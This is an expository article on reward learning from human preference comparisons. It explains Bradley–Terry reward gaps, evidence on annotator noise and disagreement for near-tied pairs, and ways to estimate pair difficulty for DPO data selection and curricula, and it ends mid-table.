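# Estimating and ordering the difficulty of preference comparisons for reward learning

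## What makes one preference comparison harder than another?

Preference learning trains an AI model from comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of response people pick. Language models usually go through this stage after learning to predict text and follow instructions. Developers rely on comparisons because they cannot write a formula for a helpful or kind answer. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

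Some comparisons take a second, such as a correct answer against a page of gibberish, while others leave a careful reader undecided, such as two competent summaries of the same article. Training sets usually record both kinds as one chosen and one rejected response, without indicating how close the decision was.

### How a comparison becomes a training signal

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label for the better one. The responses usually come from the model being trained or a closely related one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a single prompt could supply between 6 and 36 pairs.

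Other projects ask annotators to grade how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Projects usually then discard the grade and keep only which response was preferred. Human labels are expensive, so many teams use a language model as the judge. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains language-model ratings of each response, and its users commonly pair the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one. In mathematics, a program can build pairs without a judge by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one. In all of these cases, the chosen response need not be good, only better than the other.

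A reward model turns the pairs into scores. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. If $g_\phi$ is the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(g_\phi)\big], \qquad g_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score means little by itself.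 Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result about that last stage: for any reward function, the language model with the best balance of reward against drift multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. They solved this relation for the reward. What comes out is a term in the language model's own probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the second cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The language model can therefore stand in for the reward model. The score it gives a response is called the implicit reward, written here as $s_\theta$:

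$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this score in place of $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the first model close to the second. The implicit reward is positive for a response that training has made more probable and negative for one it has made less probable. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred response about 150 times more probable and the rejected one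 about 150 times less probable, the implicit rewards are roughly 0.5 and −0.5, a gap of 1.

### What a reward gap predicts

Both losses rest on one assumption about where labels come from, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward $r$ and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference alone:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

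*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the Bradley-Terry model to train simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between short video clips. The paper compared the model to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points estimates who will win. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the model as the basis of the most common reward-model objective.

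The table covers three gaps. Each is a difference in the hidden reward that the formula assumes, not in the scores of a trained reward model.

| Reward gap, A over B | Chance that an annotator prefers A | Labels for B, out of 100 | Chance that two annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 45 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 27 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.09 |

When response A's reward is only 0.2 higher than B's, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about 45 of 100 labels will still favor B. Two careful annotators will disagree about half the time, and one annotator who sees the pair again next month may well switch. Label flips on such a near-tie are therefore not evidence of bad work. At a gap of 3, 20 of 100 labels for B would be more suspicious, since the model predicts about five.

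Real annotators also make mistakes on pairs that should be obvious. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero as the gap widens. This assumption lowers the 0.95 in the last row to 0.91 but moves the 0.55 in the first row by only about half a percentage point. Near-ties are therefore a poor place to look for careless annotators, whose errors show up mainly at wide gaps.

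The exact curve relating the quality gap between two responses to an annotator's choice does not matter much here. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a workable approximation and does not claim that human values are literally a single number. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) assumes only that an annotator is more likely to pick the truly better response when the gap is larger. This assumption is enough to make labels least reliable where the responses are closest in quality.

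### Three things people mean by "hard"

Researchers may call a pair hard because its two options differ little in quality, because annotators label it inconsistently, or because a model learns it late in training. A pair that is hard in one of these senses can be easy in the others.

A comparison can be hard because the two responses are close in quality. Suppose someone asks for a one-line birthday message to a colleague, and one response wishes her a day full of cake while the other wishes her a wonderful year ahead. Both are acceptable, and the choice matters little. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of difficulty as the rating of the chosen response minus the rating of the rejected one, using ratings from language models. Roughly half of the pairs had a gap below one point in both datasets they examined, UltraFeedback (about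 61,000 pairs) and a smaller one from the company Argilla (7,000 pairs).

Annotators can label a comparison inconsistently even when one response is much better than the other. Suppose two 800-word explanations of a tenancy agreement are equally well written, but one gives the notice period as one month when the contract gives it as three. The difference matters a lot to the tenant. An annotator who checks the contract will pick the correct explanation every time, but one who skims will decide on tone and might choose differently a week later.

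Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when anonymous annotators must choose one of two responses, an even split is consistent with several different situations. Every annotator may be unsure. Half may firmly favour A and half firmly favour B. Or they may all regard the responses as tied or impossible to compare, and pick one only because they have to. Asking each annotator twice reveals the firm camps, because each annotator gives the same answer both times even though two different annotators disagree half the time. Detecting ties or incomparable responses requires an option to abstain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that answers can also be inconsistent because people form some preferences on the spot, from whatever feature catches their eye, and these preferences shift with the context.

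The third kind of hardness is how hard a pair is for the model to learn. Suppose the prompt is to add 48,317 and 7,926, and the two responses are 56,243 and 56,143. Anyone with a calculator can label this pair correctly in seconds, and the gap in quality is clear because only the first answer is right. But a small language model may train for a long time before it reliably gives the correct sum the higher implicit reward.

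Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, give the real example of a correctly labelled addition with a fifteen-digit number. It fell near the point where further pairs began to harm the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. To test whether a pair is learned late only by chance in a particular run, they trained each of four models ten times and recorded, for 300 held-out pairs, the training step after which the implicit reward gap stayed above a set threshold. The models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) had earlier reported that image classifiers of similar design also learn the same pictures in a similar order.

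How late a model learns a pair is a weak guide to the size of the gap between the two responses. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by a measure that closely tracks how late a model learns them, then compared the gaps in scores from a separate reward model and from GPT-4. The gaps overlapped heavily across the three groups with both scorers. Some of the hardest pairs also had reversed labels, which can make a model learn them late regardless of its skill.

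The mismatch could also run in the other direction. Annotators sometimes favour a longer response because it looks more helpful. If they do this consistently when two responses are nearly equal in quality, a model could learn those pairs early by picking up on length.

### Choosing pairs and ordering them

One way to use difficulty scores is to train on easy examples first. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) formally defined a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions that begins with most of the weight on easy examples. At each step the variety of examples increases and no example's weight falls, until every example has its full weight. In one experiment, a network learned squares, circles and equilateral triangles before it moved on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. It made fewer errors than a network trained only on the general shapes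 or one trained on both sets mixed together from the start. Later studies of curricula, in language modelling and elsewhere, have had mixed results.

This idea involves two separate decisions. Selection means choosing which pairs to train on, and ordering means choosing the sequence for a fixed set of pairs. The abstract of the 2009 paper combines them, describing a curriculum as "the selection and order of training examples", but two of its toy experiments test them separately. In the selection experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on points that lay on the correct side of the ideal boundary, and its error fell from 17.1% to 16.3%. They noted that this did not yet involve a curriculum. In the ordering experiment, they sorted 200 examples from easy to hard and got lower error than with a random sequence.

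By their definition, a trainer who permanently discards the hard pairs is not following a curriculum, because those pairs never receive their full weight. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) uses a looser definition, under which any sequence of selections or reweightings counts. It is therefore hard to tell from the label "curriculum" what a method's designers changed. Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and presents it from easy to hard. Either step could explain an improvement over ordinary DPO, and separating their effects requires another run on the same easy half in shuffled order.

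Hard examples were merely noise in the toy classifier, but Bengio and colleagues conceded that they can in principle be more informative than easy ones, and there are good reasons to think this applies to preference pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse habits of format and refusal and miss subtle matters such as truthfulness. Pairs with wide gaps also soon contribute little to training. In both losses, the size of a pair's update scales with $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, where the gap is the one the model currently assigns, and this factor falls from about 0.45 at a gap of 0.2 to 0.05 at a gap of 3. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) makes this argument for preferring pairs whose rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one. Sun and colleagues reach a similar recommendation from statistical theory, since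 their bound on the error in an estimated reward gap loosens as the preference probability approaches 0 or 1.

Yet the same paper assumes that annotators err most on those close pairs, and early work with language models supports this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent, and finds the ground truth least clear for pairs of similar outputs. Such pairs were common in that project because both responses came from the same model. Labels are therefore least reliable for the comparisons that could teach a reward model fine distinctions.

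## How noisy are human judgments when two responses are nearly tied?

The most direct way to measure noise in a person's judgments is to have them judge the same pair again a few days later. Few preference datasets allow this, because annotators normally see each pair once. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one such test in its study of chatbots that remember their users. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored personal details and one without. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

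The ten participants picked the same side again in 17 of the 29 cases they had first called "slightly better" (58.6%), and in 34 of the 46 they had called "much better" (73.9%). The Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but the sample is too small to establish one. If strength of preference had no effect on consistency, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five (Fisher's exact test). A 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −7 to +37 percentage points, and it is too narrow because it treats the 75 judgments as independent. The 17 out of 29 is also hard to distinguish from guessing, since a fair coin tossed 29 times would split at least that unevenly nearly half the time.

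A language model had first picked the 15 pairs with the most substantial differences from 100 candidates per person, so true near-ties were probably rare, and people might have judged them less consistently. However, the study counted people as inconsistent if they moved from "slightly better" to "about the same", even though they had not reversed their choice.

A repeat rate also makes single labels look worse than they are. If a person picks their favoured response with probability $p$ each time, independently, the two choices match with probability

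$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A match rate of 58.6% then implies a $p$ of about 0.71, and 73.9% implies about 0.85. In Bradley–Terry terms, these are reward gaps of about 0.9 and 1.7, if every pair in a group is equally hard. So even pairs rated "much better" fall well short of the gap of 3 at which 95% of labels favour the better response. The researchers still excluded the slight preferences as too inconsistent and built and tested their reward model on 291 clear preferences out of 673.

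### Agreement on close and distinct pairs

Most of the older evidence compares different people with each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) asked labelers to mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than another. People use such scales differently, so the team set a separate confidence cut-off for each labeler, above which it expected that person's labels to match the researchers' own 80% of the time.

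Researchers in the project agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from a single trained model, and about 80% of the easiest, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person. Agreement was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed together. This suggests that many disagreements came from details one reader had missed, although people who discuss a choice also tend to converge. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from 65% to 85%, but those two figures reflect both the difficulty of the pair and the skill of the labeler.

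Despite this noise, leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, although they improved its accuracy less than confident labels did.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives a finer breakdown by strength of preference. Annotators chose between two responses, then rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on held-out labels for the same criterion.

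| Annotator's stated preference | Helpfulness model matches the label | Safety model matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

An error in these figures can mean that the reward model missed a real but subtle difference or that the annotator picked the worse response, and the table doesn't show which. Meta's researchers attributed the errors to both, and added, without giving numbers, that annotators agree with each other more when the two responses are distinct. If the labels in the bottom row were random, no model could beat 50% on them except by luck. The bottom row is therefore evidence of a little information in those labels, but not of much more.

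In both the memory study and Llama 2, the person who made the choice also rated its strength. Someone who is unsure for any reason, including tiredness, may mark "slightly better" and also be inconsistent. But the pattern also holds when the gap is measured separately from the person's choice. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems redraw scientific figures as editable slides, used an automated judge to measure the gap. People's choices matched the judge's about half the time when its scores differed by less than two points, and 87% of the time when they differed by more than ten. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect for long research answers. Human agreement was substantially higher among three systems of clearly different quality than among six that included several close rivals.

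### Larger datasets with repeated labels

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are much larger and record both the strength of each preference and several judgments per pair. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero because the team wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of declaring a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 annotators.

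The reported agreement in the newer dataset is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and the weighted version penalises large differences most. But the team calculated this figure after keeping only the three closest labels for each pair and dropping pairs where those three still spanned more than two points. In the earlier dataset, the same filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and also removing pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

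Those zero-average pairs made up 22% of what was left after the outliers were removed. Because the scale has no zero, three labels can pass the filter and still have an average that rounds to zero only if two people slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used HelpSteer3 to test whether preference strength predicts agreement. It hid one annotator's label and, where the remaining annotators agreed on a side, checked whether the hidden label matched. The hidden label matched 96% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher. The 100% figure results from the dataset's filter. If two people answered 2 and a third answered −1, the labels would span three points and the pair would be excluded. The filter also inflates the 96% figure,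 so neither is a fair estimate of how often people agree in unfiltered data.

A "slightly better" from one group of annotators may also not mark the same gap as a "slightly better" from another. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one contractor most often gave a clear "better", while those from another, who handled the non-English pairs, mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale. The first contractor may have trained its staff to be decisive, or the non-English prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses.

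### Four sources of inconsistency

Labels on a near-tie can conflict because of random error, because something like length or position biases people toward one response, because people really disagree, or because they have no preference. Collecting more labels solves only the problem of random error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states that averaging works only if every label is a noisy sample of the same fixed probability of preferring one response. This fails if, for example, the annotators' state changes while they work, and preference datasets rarely record anything that would reveal such a change.

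Random errors occur when an annotator misreads a sentence or wavers between two close options. A majority vote over many labels cancels these errors out, but it needs more labels when the gap between the responses is small. At a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.2, a single label favours the better response 55% of the time, and a majority of three does so 57% of the time. Reaching 95% takes a majority vote over about 270 labels. At a gap of 1, a single label is right 73% of the time, and a majority of three is right 82% of the time.

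Stiennon and colleagues' data give a rough check on how much of the noise is of this kind. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three labelers agreed 77% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard and everyone, including the researchers, made independent errors at the same rate, the 72% would imply that each person picked the better summary about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then pick it about 92% of the time but agree with a researcher only 78% of the time, because the researcher is also sometimes wrong. If instead 44% of the comparisons were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin flips, single labelers would still agree with researchers 72% of the time, but a majority vote would not raise agreement. The actual 77% is close to the first case, which suggests that a good part of the noise was ordinary error,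 though the paper gives no margin of error for that figure.

By the same arithmetic, a model can match an expert's label more often than two experts agree with each other, although agreement rates are commonly read as an upper bound. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels. But if all pairs were equally hard, a model that always chose the response most experts favour would match a single expert's label about 83% of the time.

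Annotators' bias towards a response's length or position can make the majority label wrong when two responses are nearly tied. Suppose A is better than B by 0.2, but B is longer, and length adds 0.5 to B's appeal for every annotator. Each label then has only a 43% chance of favouring A. A majority of three labels favours A 39% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 7% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the wrong answer look more certain. The same bias matters little when A is better by 3, where it lowers the chance of a correct label from 95% to 92%.

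Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference may have been biased towards the second response. They favoured it in about 56% of the pairs with a slight overall preference, but in only about 52% of those with a stronger one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues caution that better models may have happened to supply the second response more often. Varying the order of responses between annotators turns a position effect into random error, which averages out. The effect of length is harder to remove, because a long response is long in either position. In the memory study, extra headings and greater length were the two strongest predictors of which answer people clearly preferred, ahead of how relevant the stored details were. This is not necessarily a bias, because a longer answer may also contain more of what the person wanted.

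The way a project collects its labels can also influence them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which changing the interface and people's training shifted their stated preferences, although the reward behind the options stayed the same.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual labels that dataset builders usually merge or filter out. The labels came from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Even after setting aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators took opposite sides on 24% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of all MultiPref pairs. On 15% and 11% of all pairs, respectively, annotators had significant preferences in both directions. These last cases suggest real disagreement. Near-tie noise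 is unlikely to explain them, because a person torn between two equal responses should seldom call one significantly better.

Three of the researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset to find causes of the disagreement. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Outright errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. Their evidence only partly supports this, because they inferred the causes from the text and had no repeated judgments to show whether each annotator would make the same choice again. The research-report study gives their conclusion some further support, since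 its experts agreed more on law and regulation (kappa 0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

When people firmly disagree, more labels measure the split more precisely but don't remove it. If 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, the majority label is A, which doesn't show that 40 people preferred B.

When annotators can declare a tie, many of their disagreements are mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both people preferred one answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. If annotators must choose, collecting more votes can reveal that a pair is evenly split, but any lead one response has is due to luck or an irrelevant influence.

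People may also be unaware of how weakly they hold a choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online annotators to pick the better of two chatbot responses and then justify the choice. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the rejected response as their pick. The annotators failed to notice in 91% of the 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. This does not prove that they had no preference, because the page did not show the two responses side by side, and a person could have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten the wording. Some of the justifications fitted the original choice.

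Wu's annotators matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used early dataset from Anthropic, only 56% of the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports 59% for new annotators on the same dataset, and the dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement with their annotators. Rates this low could come from any of the four sources.

### Whether a label reflects a preference at all

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers should address this last problem first, checking whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. It sorts annotators' answers into four types.

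| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view and answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task or the reading of it went wrong | Fix the task or screen annotators |
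| Genuine preference | The person holds a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it, and keep differences between people |

One study examined two existing datasets, including PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. It found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

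These are shares of the inconsistent cases only, so they do not show that most PRISM scores reflect no real preference. The sorting is also partly circular. The paper classifies an inconsistency as a non-attitude, rather than a constructed preference, when there is no basis for a preference, and then reports that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where the same person rated both versions, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

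Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgment of harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's summary reports this difference as the shift in mean ratings caused by the filtering, but dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

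The researchers take this difference as a sign that inconsistency is biased toward leniency and does not cancel out. Part of the difference could also arise because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

These results all concern ratings of single items, so they apply only loosely to pairwise choices. A person might score a response 87 one week and 54 the next because they are using the scale more harshly, yet still prefer it to the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than judging an abstract quality. They also concede that many labels probably reflect stable preferences, particularly where there are "clear quality differences between responses", which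 near-ties lack by definition.

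## How can the difficulty of a pair be estimated?

Asking people to judge every pair several times would show which pairs they find hard, but most datasets have only one label per pair. Researchers therefore estimate difficulty from data that is easier to collect, such as a score for each response, a model's behaviour during training, or the time an annotator took. These estimates measure different kinds of difficulty and can rank the same pairs very differently.

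### Gaps between ratings and reward-model scores

The simplest estimate is the rating gap that Pang and colleagues use. If $q(x,y)$ is the rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the gap is

$$\Delta_q = q(x,y_w) - q(x,y_l)$$

and a small gap marks a hard pair. In one of UltraFeedback's widest-gap pairs, the prompt asks the model to forget all prior prompts and respond with "OK". A language-model judge gave "OK" a 10 and a cheerful offer of help a 2. The rating gap costs nothing if the dataset already includes ratings, and otherwise one judge call per response. It measures how close two responses are in quality, as far as the judge can tell.

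An outside reward model, meaning one trained separately from the language model, can supply the scores instead:

$$\Delta_r = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses measures how close the responses are in quality. Computing it takes two forward passes per pair (a forward pass is one run of the network over a text). Reward models use different scales, so a gap of 2 from one model may not equal a gap of 2 from another. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the accuracy of preference models with roughly 100 million to 10 billion parameters follows the logistic function of their score gap.

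This relation holds only on average, and two good reward models can disagree about a particular pair. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) took pairs with the largest score gaps under one strong reward model and rescored them with another that performs similarly on a standard benchmark. Some of the pairs were ambiguous under the second model's scores.

### The implicit reward gap

A language model trained with DPO can score pairs itself, through its implicit reward:

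$$\Delta_s = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$$

A small gap means that the model barely separates the two responses, so the score measures difficulty for a model. Scoring a pair takes four forward passes, because both the trained model and its starting version must process both responses. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, timed the procedure on a dataset of 77,000 pairs. Scoring every pair, selecting a tenth and training on that tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs. They scored the pairs with an existing DPO-trained model, and anyone without one would have to train it first.

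Researchers disagree about how to treat negative gaps, which arise when the model favours the rejected response. Qi and colleagues keep the sign, so the most negative gaps count as the hardest. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that drops the sign, so −5 is as far from a tie as +5. Without the sign, the gap shows how strongly the model favours one response over the other, but not whether it agrees with the label.

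The weight on a pair's update, $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, keeps rising towards 1 as the gap becomes more negative. Qi and colleagues justify their score by arguing that the training signal is strongest when the gap is zero, but this is true only if no gap is negative. Their ranking puts pairs with negative gaps first, and some of those pairs will have reversed labels.

The implicit reward is also summed over every token (a word or part of a word), so long responses can produce large reward gaps. Qi and colleagues tried dividing each response's reward by its length, but kept the undivided version because it selected slightly better training data.

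Implicit and outside gaps are only weakly related. Deng and colleagues found that UltraFeedback pairs with large positive implicit gaps had outside gaps ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. Implicit gaps from two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, correlated strongly with each other. A small model can therefore often replace a larger one from the same family, which saves compute, but the two models may also misjudge the same pairs.

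### Similarity to the model's own answer

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, estimate difficulty before any preference training. They have the starting model answer the prompt, then measure whether its answer $\hat{y}$ is closer to the preferred or the rejected response:

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_l})$$

Here $e$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 for texts with similar embeddings. A pair is easy if $m$ is large and positive, because the model's own answer is already similar to the preferred response, and hard if $m$ is negative. The method requires generating one answer per prompt and computing three embeddings with a small encoder.

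This score suits safety data, where one response often refuses a request and the other complies. It would probably work badly on two long sums that differ by a digit, since their embeddings would be almost identical. It also depends on a single randomly sampled answer, and the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens of each text. Kumar and colleagues expect the cut-off to have little effect because the safety-relevant part of a response usually comes early.

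### Learned step and validation loss

The learned step that Gao and colleagues recorded for each pair is the earliest one after which the implicit reward gap stays above a threshold of 0.4:

$$\mathrm{LS} = \min\{\,t_0 : \Delta_{s,t} > 0.4 \ \text{ for every } t > t_0\,\}$$

$\Delta_{s,t}$ is the implicit gap after training step $t$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance of preferring the chosen response. The gap must stay above the threshold, so a brief crossing does not count. Gao and colleagues apply the measure only to pairs left out of training, because otherwise it would partly reflect when each pair appeared in training.

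The learned step takes a lot of compute because it scores every pair after every update. A run with 300 pairs and 948 updates requires about 284,000 scorings. With all of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs, the same number of updates would require about 58 million.

Validation loss is a cheaper substitute, which Gao and colleagues compute as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
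2. Train one copy of the starting model on each half with DPO.
3. Use each trained copy to score the half it was not trained on.
4. Repeat with two more random splits, which gives six trained copies and three scores for each pair.
5. Average the three scores.

Each score is the ordinary DPO loss for that pair:

$$\mathrm{VL} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_{\hat{s}})$$

$\Delta_{\hat{s}}$ is the implicit gap from a copy that never trained on the pair. The loss is 0.05 when this gap is 3, 0.69 when it is zero and 3.05 when it is −3. Gao and colleagues call the six copies reference models, but these copies are not the frozen starting model in the DPO formula. Training six copies, each on half the data, takes about as much compute as three full training runs.

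Validation loss and the learned step rank pairs in nearly the same order. Gao and colleagues averaged each measure over several runs and found a Spearman's rank correlation between 0.923 and 0.934 for the four models they tested, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Validation loss is therefore a good stand-in for the learned step, but the agreement is not independent evidence that either one measures difficulty, because both come from the implicit reward gap. For a single trained copy, ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest signed gap. The main advantage of validation loss over the score Qi and colleagues use is that the scoring model was not trained on the pair and starts from the same point as the model to be trained.

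### What a stable learning order leaves open

The learning order described earlier was stable across runs with different random seeds and different samples of the training data, so difficulty in this sense is repeatable. But the held-out pairs and their labels were the same in every run, so any fixed property of a pair that delays learning, such as a wrong label, would make that pair look difficult every time.

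Examples from the smaller Argilla dataset suggest several causes of difficulty. In the three pairs with the lowest validation loss, the chosen response was plain and the rejected one was full of giggles and bouncing. Pairs around the 60th percentile had correct labels but needed particular skills, such as translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues judged two of the three pairs with the highest loss to be mislabelled. One prompt asked for a line about a ferry trip to be punctuated. The rejected response did this, while the chosen one went on to describe the scenery at length.

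In the other mislabelled pair, the chosen response gushed about going to the World Cup and the rejected one correctly answered "Yes." A model that has learned to score gushing responses lower will agree with the labels on the easiest pairs but disagree with the label on this one. The pair then has a high loss because its label conflicts with the rest of the dataset, not because the difference between the responses is subtle.

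Nine examples are too few to show how common each cause is, but Gao and colleagues found that reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help training, which suggests that most of those labels were correct. Response length does not explain the difficulty order either. Harder pairs tended to have longer responses, but the lengths overlapped heavily between easy and hard pairs.

### One pair under several scores

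Huang and colleagues describe a pair from a dataset labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. ArmoRM scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, so the wrong answer became the "chosen" response. The language model favoured the correct answer, with an implicit gap of −5.5.

| Score | Value for this pair | How hard the pair looks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reward gap | 6.2 | Easy, because the scores are far apart |
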